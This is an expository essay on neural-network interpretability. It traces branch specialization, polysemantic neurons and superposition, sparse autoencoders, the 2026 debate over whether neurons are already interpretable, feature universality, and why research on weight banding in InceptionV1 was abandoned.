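If each curve-related feature had an independent one-in-five chance of forming in this branch, the probability that all 30 would form there is 0.2^30, or about 1 in 10^21. That rules out luck, but the branch's larger filters may suit curves better. Voss's group point out that the 5 by 5 branch in mixed3a, the layer just before, specialized in colour instead, although the two layers have fairly similar features. AlexNet is better evidence that specialization doesn't require different filter sizes, because its two branches had filters of the same size and still specialized.

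The group suspect a feedback loop. If one branch happens to start with slightly more curve features than the others, its next layer can build circles and spirals more easily, which makes curves more useful in the layer before. They call this an intuition and didn't test it.

If a feedback loop were the only cause, chance would also determine which features end up together. But the group found that colour and black-and-white filters separated consistently when it retrained AlexNet, when it split the early layers of other networks in two, and when it trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. It therefore proposed that branches only expose a division that already exists in ordinary networks.

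To check, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and ignored the signs. They then split this table of weights W into a sum of simpler patterns, a method called singular value decomposition:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs a pattern across the neurons of one layer (u) with a pattern across the neurons of the other (v), and σ gives the strength of the pairing. The main pattern separated colour from black and white. The next appeared to separate filters by frequency, or how fine the detail is. This suggested that a network with four branches would also divide its filters by frequency, and a small network the group built to test this seemed to do so.

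These results support the explanation for the first two layers, but they don't extend to the curve branch. The group had studied only one such branch carefully and called its evidence for others anecdotal. It is also unclear why a network without branches would separate colour from black and white.

It isn't clear whether anyone has tested the feedback loop since. Explicit branches were already becoming less common in 2021. Their closest equivalents in 2026 are in mixture-of-experts language models, which divide a layer into many blocks and use only a few for each piece of text. A separate component, which InceptionV1 lacks, chooses the blocks and could itself cause them to specialize.

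### Neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* called polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, a major challenge for the circuits approach. Its example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues wrote that the neuron was not responding to a feature that cats and cars share. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 relationships.

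Their explanation was superposition, the idea that a network spreads one feature over many neurons to save space. They had found a neuron that detected cars, but in the next layer the signal seemed to be spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. A layer with n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A layer could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active together.

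Olah's group hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks that don't mix features. The main tool for unfolding became the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity x of one layer. It computes a much longer list of features f and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Ax + b), x̂ = Df + c

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i. The second term keeps most features at zero, so that only a few account for each picture. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) corrected small errors in a widely used copy of the thread's model, applied this method to the corrected copy, and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. This fits superposition, but a more ordinary explanation is that a curve whose angle lies between those of two detectors partly activates both, and an autoencoder with spare features may give that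 combination its own feature.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and *Weight Banding* and had helped introduce superposition, withdrew the original evidence for it. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The evidence was the car circuit, which Cammarata and Olah had found in 2019 and which was the only example of superposition Cammarata ever saw. According to the essay, no later neuron reads the supposed hidden combination. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports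 that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of explanation.

Much of the new evidence comes from InceptionV1's last layer, where Petrov's group found the bands. The original researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After design changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated concepts. The redesigned networks would be a natural place to look for bands.

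The essay extends the argument to language models, where earlier results had been discouraging. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a result in which GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. In the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and use different criteria. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

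*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel writer John. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but it makes that finding less of an obstacle to interpreting neurons.

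Even if each neuron does only one thing, a network may use too many neurons at once for anyone to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that only a small share matters at a time. In the model tested, keeping only the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the selected blocks raised prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

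Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. For InceptionV1, though, the case for superposition is much weaker than it looked in 2020, because its main example was a single circuit and one of the two people who found that circuit no longer believes in it.

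### The same features in every network?

*Zoom In* also proposed universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. It acknowledged that its evidence was anecdotal. It reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet50, and some low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places.

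Finding neurons that are active on the same pictures is not enough to establish universality, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often be active together and still be different features. Olah's group wanted researchers to characterize features carefully in many networks, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. If universality holds, a catalogue of features from one network would help researchers understand the next, but if it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

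The evidence since then supports a limited version. Guth and Ménard found shared spatial patterns even in networks trained with random labels, but two networks can build different features from the same patterns. Cammarata's retrained networks suggest that features also depend on a network's size, since a large network may have many specific car neurons where a small one has a single general car neuron. The two networks could not then match exactly, even if both had learned about cars in much the same way.

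Structural phenomena need not be universal either. AlexNet has no bands, and some networks lost theirs when Petrov's group removed the pooling. It may be more useful to ask which designs produce such a pattern than whether every network has it.

### Why did no one pursue the bands?

None of the six authors appears to have explained publicly why the work stopped. The closest thing to an official reason is the journal's break from publishing, which Distill (2021) announced on 2 July 2021, twelve weeks after the banding article. The break was to last one year but might become indefinite. The volunteer editors were burnt out, having at times spent more than 50 hours improving a single submission. They also no longer believed that publishing in a journal made institutions take unconventional work more seriously. Olah and Cammarata helped draft the announcement.

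The break can't be the whole explanation, because Distill allowed existing threads to continue and encouraged authors to publish on their own websites with its template. The thread's dependence on a few people probably mattered more. Its authors decided which new articles to accept, so outsiders had little to join once those authors had turned to other work.

Several of them did turn to other work. All six people who wrote *Zoom In* were at OpenAI in March 2020. Olah left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* cites a 2025 paper on circuits in language models by Olah, Shan Carter, who also co-wrote *Zoom In*, and others. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain the neurons of language models automatically, and later joined the interpretability company Goodfire.

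*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Olah and others at Anthropic, argued that language models were spreading quickly and developing unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. In a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), it said that understanding the models' computations might help researchers anticipate safety problems. This explains why researchers took up language models, but not why they dropped any particular question about vision.

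Weight banding was also especially hard to carry over to language models. Polysemantic neurons exist in those models, so work on them could continue there, but banding requires filters with rows and columns, and text has no vertical direction. The layers that contain a language model's neurons also process each position separately, so they have no spatial grid of weights in which stripes could form.

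The field's methods also changed. Cammarata writes that researchers began by studying neurons and their connections directly, then moved to tools such as sparse autoencoders because networks looked hopelessly tangled. Cammarata says those who used these tools usually ignored the original network. They would have had little reason to look at the arrangement of its weights, the only place where the bands are visible.

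The article gave people still working on image classifiers little practical reason to follow it up. *Weight Banding* makes no recommendation, doubts whether interpretability had yet significantly improved network design, and suggests that the field would attract more researchers if it did. Evidence that removing the bands made a classifier more or less accurate might have interested people who build classifiers. Cost is a less likely obstacle, since each experiment needed only an ordinary ImageNet training run, which many university groups could afford.
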